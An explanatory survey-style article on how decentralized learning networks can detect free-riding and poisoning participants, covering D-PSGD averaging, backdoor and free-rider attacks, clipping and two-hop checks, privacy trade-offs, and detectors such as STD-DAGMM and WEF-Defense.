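# Detecting free-riders and malicious participants in decentralized learning

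## What is decentralized learning, and how can a participant cheat in it?

In decentralized learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each participant trains its own copy of the model on its own data, sends the trained copy to its neighbours (the few participants it is directly linked to), and averages the copies it receives with its own. The participants repeat these steps until their models stop changing much. The method is used in healthcare, energy and finance, where privacy rules often keep records from leaving the organisation that collected them.

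The model is usually a neural network, whose parameters are a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. After training locally, a participant sends its neighbours an update, which contains either the parameters or the change in them. The neighbours see only these numbers, not how they were produced, so a participant can send an update without having done any training, or send one tuned to do damage.

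### One round of training

The standard recipe is decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent (D-PSGD), which Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed in detail. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, still describe it as the most widely adopted baseline in the field. A round consists of a local training step and an averaging step:

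$$\theta_i^{t+1/2} = \theta_i^{t} - \eta\, g_i(\theta_i^{t})$$

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} W_{ij}\, \theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

Here $i$ is a participant, $t$ is the round number, and $\theta_i^t$ is the list of parameters that participant $i$ holds when the round begins. The gradient $g_i(\theta_i^t)$ gives, for every parameter, how fast the model's error on a random batch of $i$'s own data would rise if that parameter grew, so subtracting it lowers the error. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The superscript $t+1/2$ marks the model after training and before averaging. Participant $i$ sends this half-way model to its neighbours, the set $N(i)$, and receives the half-way model of each neighbour $j$. In many systems, participants take several local steps before they send anything, repeating the first equation for each step.

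The mixing weight $W_{ij}$ is how much neighbour $j$'s model counts when participant $i$ averages the models. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) states the usual conditions. A participant gives positive weight to itself and its neighbours and zero weight to everyone else, its weights add up to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. Participants can work out such weights by talking only to their neighbours, but nothing forces a dishonest participant to use them.

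For example, suppose a participant has three neighbours and gives its own model and each of theirs a weight of 1/4. If its value for one parameter is 0.9 after local training, and the neighbours send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, its new value is the average, 1.1. It starts the next round of training from there. If everyone follows the rules and no part of the network is cut off, repeated averaging pulls all the copies towards each other, and information from distant participants arrives through the ones in between.

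Lian and colleagues order the steps slightly differently. In their version, a participant averages its neighbours' models from before the latest training step while it computes its own gradient, so communication and computation can overlap, which saves time. They note that their analysis still holds if the steps are swapped.

Federated learning, which is better known, uses a central server. In each round the server picks some participants, sends them the current model, collects what they return and averages it into a new model for everyone. The server can therefore compare all of a round's updates, and most methods of detecting cheats start with that comparison. With $n$ participants, the server handles a number of messages proportional to $n$, whereas the busiest participant in D-PSGD handles only as many as it has neighbours, which in a ring is two regardless of the ring's size. On slow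 networks, Lian and colleagues measured speeds up to ten times those of well-tuned centralized training. The saving depends on keeping the network sparse, since a network in which every participant exchanges messages with every other needs on the order of $n^2$ messages a round, but participants in a sparse network have few neighbours and therefore few updates to compare.

Some systems fall in between. *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, 2021) introduced one for hospitals that has no permanent server. According to *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* (Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues, 2026), in the free edition of Hewlett-Packard Enterprise's swarm learning software, a randomly chosen leader merges everyone's parameters at each synchronization. While merging them, the leader can see all the parameters, as a server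 would.

### Why honest updates differ

Participants seldom hold similar data, so their honest updates can differ widely, which makes a strange update harder to notice. For example, a children's hospital and a cancer centre might train a model together to read brain scans. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, a study of brain-tumour imaging, lists what can differ between two such institutions: the make and field strength of the scanner, the scanning protocol, the age and background of the patients, the mix of diseases, and the habits of the doctors who label the images. The cancer centre's training pushes the shared model towards finding tumours, while the children's hospital's training pushes it in a different direction, even though both are training honestly.

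Such differences between participants' local data are called heterogeneity. He and colleagues measure it as the mean squared distance between each honest participant's true gradient, taken over all its data, and the average of those gradients. They require this quantity to be at most $\zeta^2$ at any setting of the parameters. When $\zeta^2$ is zero, honest participants' updates differ only because each participant works from a random batch. As $\zeta^2$ grows, so does the range of updates that an honest participant might send, and a dishonest one can go unnoticed by sending any update within that range.

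Clinical data can be very uneven. The blood samples in the 2021 Swarm Learning work came from 127 studies that had substantial biases and differed in their balance of patients and healthy controls. Mantovani and colleagues wanted to measure what a new hospital's data volume adds to a network. They deliberately excluded heterogeneity from their experiments because it would have obscured that effect, but someone looking for cheats in a working network cannot exclude it.

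### Saving effort and doing harm

A free-rider takes the jointly trained model but does little or none of the training. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists lack of data, privacy concerns and lack of computing power as reasons for free-riding, none of which involves ill will towards the other participants. The simplest way to free-ride is to send back the model one already had, or random numbers in the right format, though there are better disguises. A free-rider may also do some training. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), the simulated free-rider trains on a tiny amount of data, copied until it matches the size of an average participant's dataset.

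A malicious participant wants to change what other people's models do by sending its neighbours corrupted parameters, which is called poisoning. The attacker can train normally on manipulated examples, such as images with wrong labels (data poisoning), or alter the parameters directly before sending them (model poisoning).

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks that degrade a model overall from attacks that change its output on a few chosen inputs. These are usually called untargeted and targeted poisoning. Untargeted poisoning tends to lower the model's measured accuracy, while targeted poisoning can leave it almost unchanged.

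The backdoor is the version that matters most for decentralized learning. The attacker picks a target label and a trigger, such as a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of an image. If the attack succeeds, the model classifies clean images about as well as before but assigns the target label to nearly any image that carries the trigger. An honest participant who tests the model on its own images will find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the square. Biswas and colleagues ran this attack in a network of 16 participants with a single attacker and heterogeneous data, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With no defence in place, the honest participants' models assigned the target label to more than 60% of images with the trigger on average, and the models of the attacker's direct neighbours did so for more than 80%.

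Distance from the attacker thus gives only partial protection, and under plain averaging it may give none. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how one attacker can shift the model of a participant it has no link to. At each participant along the way, averaging divides the attacker's shift by the number of neighbours plus one, so the attacker multiplies the shift by those factors in advance. If every participant has three neighbours and the victim is two links away, the attacker adds sixteen times the shift it wants, and two rounds later the victim's model has moved by the full amount. The first neighbour receives a very odd update but has no rule for acting on it.

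A third motive fits neither description well. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023; current version covers work up to early 2026) discusses an attack in which some participants manipulate what they send so that their own models end up better than everybody else's. These participants need the training, so they don't want it to collapse, but they count as malicious here because they harm other participants' models on purpose.

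Researchers call a participant Byzantine when it may send any message. The term comes from the older theory of unreliable computer networks and describes behaviour regardless of motive, and He and colleagues use it for malfunctioning participants as well as malicious ones. In their definition, Byzantine participants can also work together, know everyone's data and models, and send a different message to each neighbour. This pessimistic assumption is useful because a defence that works under it also works against milder faults and attacks.

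Motive is hard to infer from an update, because even a free-rider who only wants to save electricity harms its neighbours' models. Suppose the four participants in the earlier example start a round with identical models, and honest training would raise the parameter by 0.1. If one of them skips training and sends its old value, the average rises by only 0.075, so the round loses a quarter of its progress. Sending random numbers does more harm, since it adds noise to everyone's average. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation* also allows for free-riders who are malicious and try to derail the training.

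Faults also make cheating harder to identify. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, list low-quality data and unreliable connections among the ordinary causes of a bad result. A hospital computer that keeps resending last week's model because of a software error looks like a free-rider, and one with a corrupted disk may look like an attacker. A faulty device usually needs repair, but its neighbours can judge it only by the numbers it sends.

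### Identifying, rejecting and limiting

A test that sorts updates can produce a false alarm, which is an honest participant or update judged bad, or a miss, which is a bad one judged honest. Most tests compute a score for each update and accept the update if its score falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Heterogeneity makes this trade-off worse because it gives honest updates high scores. Biswas and colleagues describe a typical case in which a participant whose data come mostly from one class sends updates that push the model towards that class, and a neighbour may mistake this for a backdoor.

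What should happen after the test is a separate question, and the terms for it in the literature are inconsistent. Raynal and Troncoso found the same kind of function called a robust aggregator, a Byzantine-resilient defence, a scoring mechanism and a poisoning detector, although these names cover three different aims.

Identifying a cheater means reaching a verdict about a participant that has consequences beyond the current round. Argus, which Biswas and colleagues built, keeps a record for each of a participant's neighbours. A neighbour becomes a suspect after a set number of consecutive rejected updates. If enough further rejections follow within a fixed period, the participant permanently stops dealing with that neighbour.

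A participant that rejects an update leaves only that update out of the round's average, and may accept the same neighbour's next one. In the example above, suppose the neighbour who sent 1.4 had sent 41.4 instead. The plain average would jump from 1.1 to 11.1. If the participant rejects that update and averages the rest, it gets 1.0.

Limiting means accepting every update but capping what each can do. The method of He and colleagues, ClippedGossip, does this by clipping. The participant measures how far a neighbour's model lies from its own, and if the distance exceeds a radius $\tau$, it shortens the difference to exactly $\tau$:

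$$\text{clip}(z, \tau) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z, \qquad z = \theta_j - \theta_i$$

where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the length of the difference $z$. With a radius of 0.3, the update of 41.4 counts as 1.2 and the average comes to 1.05. The honest update of 1.4 would also count as 1.2, and the average would again be 1.05. Clipping accuses nobody and needs no verdict, but an honest participant with unusual data loses part of its influence in the same way as an attacker.

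The choice among these aims depends on the type of cheating. Limiting the effect of what a cheater sends may be enough against poisoning, provided that the remaining damage is small. It does not stop free-riding, because a free-rider gains from what it receives and loses nothing when its neighbours clip or discard what it sends. To stop free-riding, the neighbours have to identify the free-rider and either stop sending it their models or penalize it in some other way.

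### A literature built around servers

Most of the known attacks and defences come from federated learning. NIST says researchers designed most model poisoning attacks for a setting with a server. Biswas and colleagues cite nineteen works on countering backdoors in federated learning and find that all of them rely in some way on a coordinator that sees every update in the round. They know of only one earlier method explicitly meant to counter backdoors in fully decentralized training, and it clips updates without detecting anything. Gabrielli and colleagues list another, BR-DFL, in which a participant learns from its neighbours' predictions on clean data instead of averaging in their parameters.

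Their survey suggests that the literature on decentralized learning is thin. From 123 search results, they kept 35 works in which the participants do the aggregation and which add something substantially new. Of these, 23 use direct exchange between participants and 12 use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Only five of the 23 address security. One presents the competitive attack described above, and another checks that participants have computed correctly but does not deal with poisoning. The other three defend against poisoned updates. None of the 23 offers a worked-out incentive to contribute, so free-riding has had even less attention.

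Some systems that claim to have no server still centralize part of the work. One of the 23, GossipFL, has a central entity decide who exchanges models with whom, and many of the blockchain designs have a special group of participants check updates, which Gabrielli and colleagues compare to the hierarchy of federated learning. They also warn against using a server's defences unchanged in decentralized networks. Many of those defences work only if fewer than half of the updates being combined are bad, or in some cases fewer than a third. That is a reasonable assumption for a server that samples from a large population, but not for a participant with three neighbours, two of whom may be malicious even when almost everyone else in the network is honest.

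## What can a participant observe about its neighbours?

A participant cannot watch its neighbours train, so it has to judge them by other evidence. It holds each neighbour's latest update and can keep earlier ones. It can test a neighbour's model on its own data and record whether and when messages arrive. Some protocols also let it receive reports about participants further away. Each kind of evidence requires storage, computation or network traffic, or reduces privacy, and each has gaps that a careful cheat can exploit.

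### The signals and their costs

A participant already has each neighbour's latest update, because it needs the update for averaging. It can measure how far a neighbour's parameters are from its own, or check whether they have moved in the same direction as everyone else's. These comparisons find large or unusual changes, but they miss the simplest kind of free-riding. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020), which studied the problem with a server, points out that a search for outliers cannot find a participant who returns the shared model unchanged, because that update looks normal.

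A participant that keeps its neighbours' past updates can spot a neighbour whose model never changes, or one whose model drifts steadily in one direction even though each step looks harmless. Storing these updates takes up to one full model's worth of space per neighbour per round, though running totals are enough for some purposes.

Testing a neighbour's model on the participant's own data takes computation and, above all, examples that the participant has not used for training. Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *SAGE*, worked out how many examples a participant needs to pick the best of its neighbours reliably. Their rule is certain to reach a decision, except with probability $\delta$, once the number of examples $m$ satisfies

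$$m > \frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{2dL}{\delta}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible error on one example, $\Delta$ is the gap in average error between the best neighbour and the runner-up, $d$ is the number of neighbours and $L$ is how many times the participant looks at the scores. With six neighbours, four looks and a 10% chance of failure, a gap of 20 percentage points calls for about 1,200 examples and a gap of 10 points for about 4,900. They also proved that no cleverer rule escapes the growth with $1/\Delta^2$.

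Participants in the experiments had at most 128 examples for each decision. Two rules that always chose the neighbour with the best score did worse than random choice in all twelve configurations, with mean accuracies of 35.1% and 35.3% against 37.8%. The task was to find a useful partner rather than to detect cheats. A neighbour that has ruined its model would be noticeable with far fewer examples, but a free-rider that returns a decent average might not be noticeable at all. The participant also gives up some privacy in these experiments, because it sends its test inputs to the neighbours to get predictions back. In D-PSGD, it already holds the neighbours' models and can test them locally.

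A participant can easily record when its neighbours' messages arrive, but the timing is hard to interpret. If everyone works in fixed rounds, a missing message is clear evidence of a fault or misconduct. In gossip learning, a form of decentralized learning without common rounds, participants wake up at different times. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version, in which a participant that wakes up sends its model to one neighbour chosen at random. Even an honest participant with five neighbours has about an 11% chance of sending nothing to a given neighbour in ten wake-ups.

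A participant can check a neighbour's arithmetic if the neighbour also reports the values it received from its own neighbours. The idea comes from research on consensus, in which participants repeatedly average numbers but do no training. *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021) describes a scheme in which each participant sends its new value together with the values it averaged to get it. In the paper's example, one participant reports 7.4 along with its own old value, 10, and its neighbours' values, 8, 4, 9 and 6. Anyone who receives the message can confirm that the average is 7.4, and each neighbour can confirm that its own value is reported correctly.

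A malicious participant can still lie about values that the receiver has no other way of knowing. Yuan and Ishii therefore have the receiver collect the same value through several neighbours and take the majority. If the network may contain $f$ malicious participants, the receiver needs at least $2f+1$ separate two-link routes to every neighbour's neighbour that it isn't linked to directly. A participant with three neighbours has at most three such routes, so it can tolerate at most one malicious participant. Yuan and Ishii also assume that a malicious participant sends everyone the same message, which makes it less powerful than a Byzantine one. The traffic would be heavy for neural networks, since a participant with three neighbours would send four models instead of one.

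*Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (2023) uses the same kind of check, with the neighbour's neighbours supplying the inputs themselves. *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) explains that the extra traffic makes it possible to identify a malicious participant, whereas methods that discard extreme values need only direct neighbours but can only limit that participant's influence. These checks also require the participant to know who is linked to whom. In a changing network, it learns this from other participants' claims, which may be false. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) has participants sign such claims, and the receiver weighs them by how recent they are, what other witnesses report and how reliable the source has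 been.

### How averaging blurs responsibility

A participant who correctly recognises a harmful update may still blame an honest neighbour. Suppose A is malicious, B is linked to both A and C, and A and C are not linked. B averages in A's poisoned update, trains honestly, and in the next round sends C a model still affected by that update. C can see that something is wrong with B's model but cannot trace the problem to A.

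Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe this spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. In every round the attacker injects harm of size $u$, averaging carries it one link further, and honest training wears away a fraction $\lambda$ of it. For an honest participant $d$ links from the attacker, the harm $s(t)$ present at round $t$ is at most

$$s(t) \le u\,(1-\lambda)^{d}\sum_{k=0}^{t-d}(1-\lambda)^k$$

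Before round $d$ the sum is empty, so the harm has not reached the participant. With $u = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a direct neighbour receives at most 0.8 when the harm first arrives, and a participant three links away at most 0.51. If the attacker keeps going, these ceilings rise to 4 and 2.56. The real amounts should be lower, because the formula leaves out most of the dilution from averaging. In a chain of five participants that *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) uses as an illustration, an update from one end reaches the other at 1/54 of its original strength. Pan and Tang also acknowledge that a constant rate of weakening is a simplification. Still, the model suggests that a distant participant would notice a slow drift arriving through an honest neighbour.

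### Four models and one missing step

Averaging also hides free-riding. Suppose participant $j$ holds a model with a single parameter, 4, and receives 2, 4 and 6 from its three neighbours. With equal weights, the average is 4, so $j$ starts the next round at 4. It then sends out 3.7 if it trains with a step of −0.3, or 4 if it free-rides.

Participant $i$, who contributed the 2, receives either 3.7 or 4 from $j$ and cannot tell from either number whether $j$ trained. It knows its own model and the 4 that $j$ sent a round ago, but not what $j$'s other two neighbours sent. If they had sent 3.6 and 5.2, the average would have been 3.7, and a free-rider could have sent that average without training. If they had sent 5 and 6.2, the average would have been 4.3, and an honest $j$ with the same training step would have sent 4.

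Now suppose that $i$ learns the other two models. It can compute the average that $j$ should have reached and subtract it from what $j$ sent:

$$\theta_j^{\text{sent}} - \sum_{k} W_{jk}\,\theta_k = -\eta\, g_j$$

The sum runs over $j$ and its neighbours. The remainder is $j$'s training step, which is 0 for the free-rider and −0.3 for the honest participant.

The check depends on $j$ having averaged exactly as expected. If $j$ runs a defence that rejects the 6, its average is 3.33, and after an honest training step of −0.3 it sends 3.03. Participant $i$, still expecting an average of 4, would calculate a training step of −0.97 and might suspect poisoning. The check also depends on where $i$ gets the missing models. If $j$ relays them, it can free-ride by sending the untrained average, 4, and reporting the 6 as 7.2. Then $i$ expects an average of 4.3 and calculates a training step of −0.3 that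 never took place.

A free-rider can also defeat the check without lying about anyone else's model, by adding a random number to the average before sending it. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* calls this disguised free-riding. With only one parameter, an invented step of −0.3 is identical to a real one. Real models have many parameters, so a detector can at least test whether the whole list of changes looks like the result of training.

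### From messages to statistics

A participant can detect more by keeping its neighbours' messages over a whole training run than by judging each message separately. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Detection of Insider Attacks in Distributed Projected Subgradient Algorithms*. They used a simpler relative of D-PSGD, in which participants average, take a step that lowers their error, and move the result back into an allowed range if it falls outside. The attackers ignore everyone else's messages and keep sending an agreed target value plus some noise that fades with time. The honest participants keep averaging these messages in, and eventually all arrive at the target.

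Each honest participant has to decide whether any of its neighbours is an attacker, and which one. Wu and colleagues compare two statistics for this. The temporal statistic is a neighbour's final value minus its first value, averaged over the parameters and over several complete runs. In their set-up, honest participants start at 0.5 on average and the attackers' target is 0 on average, so under attack the honest neighbours move by about −0.5 while the attacker hardly moves. The participant detects an attack when its neighbours' statistics disagree, and then identifies the neighbour that hardly moved as the attacker. It has to check for disagreement first because honest participants also show no movement on average when there is no attacker, since the correct answers average 0.5 too. A search for the neighbour that hardly moved would then flag all of them.

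The spatial statistic adds up, over all 2,000 iterations of a run, the difference between a neighbour's value and the average of the observer's neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues applied simple thresholds to both statistics and also fed them to small neural networks. They trained these networks on 30,000 labelled examples for detecting an attack and 10,000 for locating the attacker.

The tests used a network of nine participants with four neighbours each and one attacker, and measured correct detections against false alarms. The spatial statistic clearly outperformed the temporal one. With a neural network, the temporal statistic performed well after five runs, whereas the spatial one needed only two and then separated the attacker completely from its honest neighbours. The test for locating the attacker assumed that the detection step had made no mistakes. The neural networks also performed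 well, without retraining, in a network of 20 participants with three attackers.

These are good results on an easy problem. The model had two parameters, and the same answer was correct for every participant's data, so honest participants had no lasting reason to differ. The observer knew the average starting values of honest participants and attackers in advance, and it had correctly labelled attacks to learn from. When Wu and colleagues moved the honest starting values closer to the attackers' target, performance fell. The method also needs complete runs, and the attack has succeeded by the time a run ends. It looks for a participant whose values don't move, but a free-rider who returns the average has values that move with everyone else's.

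### The conflict with privacy

In the four-model example, the −0.3 that proves $j$ did some work is also private information, because it is the learning rate times a gradient that $j$ computed on its own data. Gradient inversion, one of the attacks that Pasquini and colleagues adapt to decentralized learning, reconstructs training examples from such gradients. *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (2019) had already noted that a malicious participant can infer a neighbour's data from its parameters in two consecutive rounds. As $i$ becomes better able to check $j$'s work, it also becomes better able to infer $j$'s data, which is why some free-rider detectors use privacy attacks.

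Touat and colleagues measured a milder leak, membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a participant's training data. The attack relies on models being more confident about examples they have trained on. The experiments used four datasets and 150 participants (60 for one dataset). When each participant had two fixed neighbours, the attack was right 72.0% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results are close to a worst case, because the simulated attacker saw every participant's model and used the best possible threshold for separating training records from others, which a real attacker could not set without the victim's data.

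When participants kept changing places in the network, the range fell to between 67.0% and 94.6%, and the trained models became more accurate. A stricter measure is the share of training records that the attacker finds while wrongly naming at most 1% of the other records. On the worst dataset, this share fell from 91.8% to 20.3%. Changing neighbours therefore improves privacy, but it removes the history that some detectors need. For example, Biswas and colleagues keep a record of each neighbour's rejected updates, which is of little use if the neighbour soon moves away.

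Heterogeneous data makes honest updates look suspicious, and it also makes them leak more. On a dataset of shopping records, Touat and colleagues found that very uneven data lowered the best accuracy from 77.4% to 52.4% and made membership inference considerably easier. Researchers still disagree about whether decentralized learning leaks more than federated learning. Pasquini and colleagues argue that it can never leak less, but Touat and colleagues cite a later analysis that reached the opposite conclusion.

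An observer can also infer who is linked to whom by comparing models, because averaging makes neighbours' models alike. Feng, Gao and colleagues used this similarity to reconstruct networks in *From Models to Network Topologies*. On a score where 1 means that every link is right, an attacker with everyone's models and a few known links reached 0.79 to 0.83, and one with only the models reached 0.59 to 0.67. Two-hop checks need this kind of map, but an attacker can also use it to choose targets. Feng and colleagues did not test an attacker who holds only some of the models, as an ordinary participant does.

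The usual protections work by removing evidence. One is to add random noise to every model before sending it, as in differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. Suppose the protocol in the four-model example requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An honest $j$ now sends 3.7 plus noise, and a free-rider sends 4 plus noise. More than half the time, the free-rider's noise alone will be at least as large as the honest training step of 0.3, so the free-rider no longer needs to disguise its model.

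Noise also weakens defences against poisoning. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) analysed several robust aggregation rules. The error of each rule is at most a constant times the largest distance between an honest message and the average of the honest messages. Noise scatters the honest messages, which increases this distance and gives an attacker more room to distort the result. They conclude that a network cannot maximise both privacy and robustness, although a rule with a smaller constant loses less robustness.

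Encryption removes even more evidence. Under secure aggregation, participants hide their updates behind random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose a participant's three neighbours hold 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and they add masks of 5, −3 and −2. The participant receives 6.0, −1.9 and −0.6, which add up to 3.5, the same total as the true values, so it can compute the correct average without learning any single update. If the third neighbour sends 41.4 instead, masked as 39.4, the average will be badly wrong and the participant cannot tell which neighbour caused the error.

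*Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) describes the purpose of secure aggregation as limiting each participant's access to its neighbours' combined gradients. *Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts the technique to D-PSGD with a protocol called CESAR. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) states, for the case with a server, that methods that compare individual updates do not work with masking because they need the unmasked values. The same limitation applies to distance tests between neighbours.

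Participants can test their neighbours' updates while the values stay hidden. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (2024) presents SecureDL, in which participants split their updates into shares that reveal nothing individually. They then jointly compute how closely each update's direction matches that of a known good update, and reject the ones that match poorly. Ye and colleagues warn that such joint computation often needs a lot of processing or network traffic. Participants can also run only the tests that the protocol includes, so they cannot later examine a strange update in another way.

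## How can a participant who does not train be detected?

A free-rider has to send its neighbours an update that looks like the result of training. It can make this update from random numbers, models it has received, or both. Each method leaves a statistical trace that researchers have built detectors to find. Most of the detectors run on a server that receives every participant's update, so a participant with three or four neighbours could use only parts of these detectors.

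### What free-riders send

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) first formulated the problem for federated learning. Its simplest free-rider has no data and sends random numbers between $-R$ and $R$ as its model update. If it guesses $R$ badly, its numbers are visibly larger or smaller than everyone else's. Even if it guesses well, its update points in the wrong direction. Honest updates usually overlap partly in which parameters they increase and which they decrease, whereas a random list of 200,000 numbers is almost exactly at right angles to any of them.

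A free-rider gets a better direction by replaying the last joint change. It subtracts the previous model it received from the current one and sends the difference as its own update. That difference is the average of everyone's last updates, provided the server applied the average in full. It is too short, however, because disagreements between participants cancel out in an average. If $n$ participants send updates of equal length, and the typical cosine between two of them is $c$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles), then

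$$\frac{\text{length of an honest update}}{\text{length of the average}} = \sqrt{\frac{n^2}{n + (n^2-n)\,c}}$$

With ten participants and a cosine of 0.1, an honest update is 2.3 times as long as a replay of the last change. If two free-riders both send this replay, their updates are also identical, which immediately exposes them.

The free-rider can solve both problems by adding noise to the replay. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this disguise that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which the free-rider uses this formula to calculate how much noise will make the replay as long as an honest update. In the example, the noise has to be 2.1 times as long as the replay, so most of what the free-rider sends is noise.

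The disguised free-rider described earlier adds noise to the model it received instead of replaying it. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020), Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi made this noise shrink over time because honest updates also shrink as training settles. They treated training as a continuous random process and proved that the joint model still converges with such free-riders present, though more slowly, so the free-riders still get the trained model.

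Decentralized learning makes another trick easier: a participant can pass on a neighbour's model as its own work.

| What the free-rider sends | Trace without noise | Trace with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Direction unrelated to honest updates, often the wrong size | The same |
| The model or average it already had | No change at all | Plausible size, random direction |
| A replay of the last joint change | Too short, and identical for all who replay it | Partly right direction, with noise spread evenly over the parameters |
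| A neighbour's model | Identical to the original | Strongly correlated with the original |

### Outliers among the updates

Lin and colleagues treated detection as a search for outliers. They first tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each update to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. An unusual update should have a large reconstruction error. But in a test with 100 participants and one free-rider, the free-rider, who sent random numbers with $R = 10^{-4}$, had the smallest error. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network could easily memorise such small numbers.

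Their own detector, STD-DAGMM, adds three measurements to the compressed update: the length of the reconstruction error, the angle between the update and its reconstruction, and the standard deviation of the update's values. A second part of the network learns which combinations of these numbers are common and gives each participant an "energy" that is high when its combination is improbable. The server flags participants whose energy exceeds a threshold.

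The standard deviation matters because the server may apply only a fraction of each average update, which scales down a free-rider's replay by the same factor. When the fraction was 0.3, the version without the standard deviation missed the free-rider early in training, but STD-DAGMM caught it. STD-DAGMM also caught a single free-rider who replayed the last change with well-chosen noise.

Free-riders were harder to detect when they made up 20 of the 100 participants. Lin and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen free-rider had higher energy than a randomly chosen honest participant. A useless test would score 50%. STD-DAGMM scored 96% in round 5 and 91% in round 80, but no threshold separated the two groups completely, and Lin and colleagues did not set one from which a false-alarm rate could be calculated. All the experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and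 a small two-layer network.

Later tests of STD-DAGMM were less favourable. They mostly use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused participants who are free-riders) with recall (the share of free-riders who are accused) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Recasens and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, where the free-riders used Zhu's disguise. Its F1 score was 0.71 with 10 free-riders, 0.45 with 20 and 0.00 with 40. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, also found its results unstable, with F1 scores ranging from below 0.1 to 0.98. This may be partly because the detector first learned from honest updates and Nakamura then redistributed the data among the participants before testing it. A working network could face the same problem whenever its members' data change.

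STD-DAGMM needs many updates at once because it trains a network that takes every parameter as an input. A participant with four neighbours receives only four updates a round, which is too few. It also doesn't know the averages its neighbours' models started from, so it cannot isolate their changes. It could still compare the size and spread of the models it receives. Lin and colleagues found that size exposed free-riders when each participant joined only a random selection of rounds. A free-rider's two latest models were then several rounds apart, so its replay covered several rounds of progress and was far too large. STD-DAGMM caught all 20 free-riders in that test. Free-riders in networks without common rounds might make the same mistake, although they could try to correct for it by dividing the replay by the number of rounds they missed.

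### How often each weight changes

A free-rider can imitate the result of training more easily than the steps behind it. In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore asked participants to report how often each parameter had changed substantially during local training. Real data activate some parts of a neural network much more than others, so honest training changes some parameters a lot at nearly every step and others hardly at all.

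The method, WEF-Defense, covers one layer, the last but one. After every local step, the participant calculates the average size of the changes in that layer and adds 1 to the count of each parameter $w_{jk}$ that changed by more than the average:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,k}\left|w_{jk}^{\text{new}} - w_{jk}^{\text{old}}\right|, \qquad F_{jk} \leftarrow F_{jk}+1 \;\text{ if }\; \left|w_{jk}^{\text{new}} - w_{jk}^{\text{old}}\right| > \alpha$$

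Here $H$ and $W$ are the numbers of rows and columns in the layer. Suppose the layer has four parameters, which change by 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 in one step. The average is 0.3, so only the fourth parameter's count goes up. After three honest steps, the counts might be 0, 1, 1 and 3. A free-rider who makes up the final parameters all at once has only one set of changes to count. If the free-rider multiplies the result by three to match the number of steps, every count is either 0 or 3.

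The server measures how far each participant's table of counts lies from the others', how similar its pattern is to theirs, and how high its counts are on average. For each measure, it calculates the participant's share of the whole group's deviation from the mean. It adds the three shares and flags everyone whose total is within 0.05 of the highest total. This always includes the participant with the highest total, so if nobody is free-riding, the server flags at least one honest participant in every round.

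Chen and colleagues tested WEF-Defense with ten participants on five datasets, with 10% to 90% of the participants free-riding. The server put flagged participants in a separate group with its own joint model, so that free-riders could not benefit from honest participants' work. On CIFAR-10, with similar data and one free-rider, a free-rider using noiseless replay received a model with 86.5% accuracy under plain averaging and 9.4% under WEF-Defense, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The server separated the groups in the first round when free-riders sent random or noisy updates, and in the third round when they sent replays.

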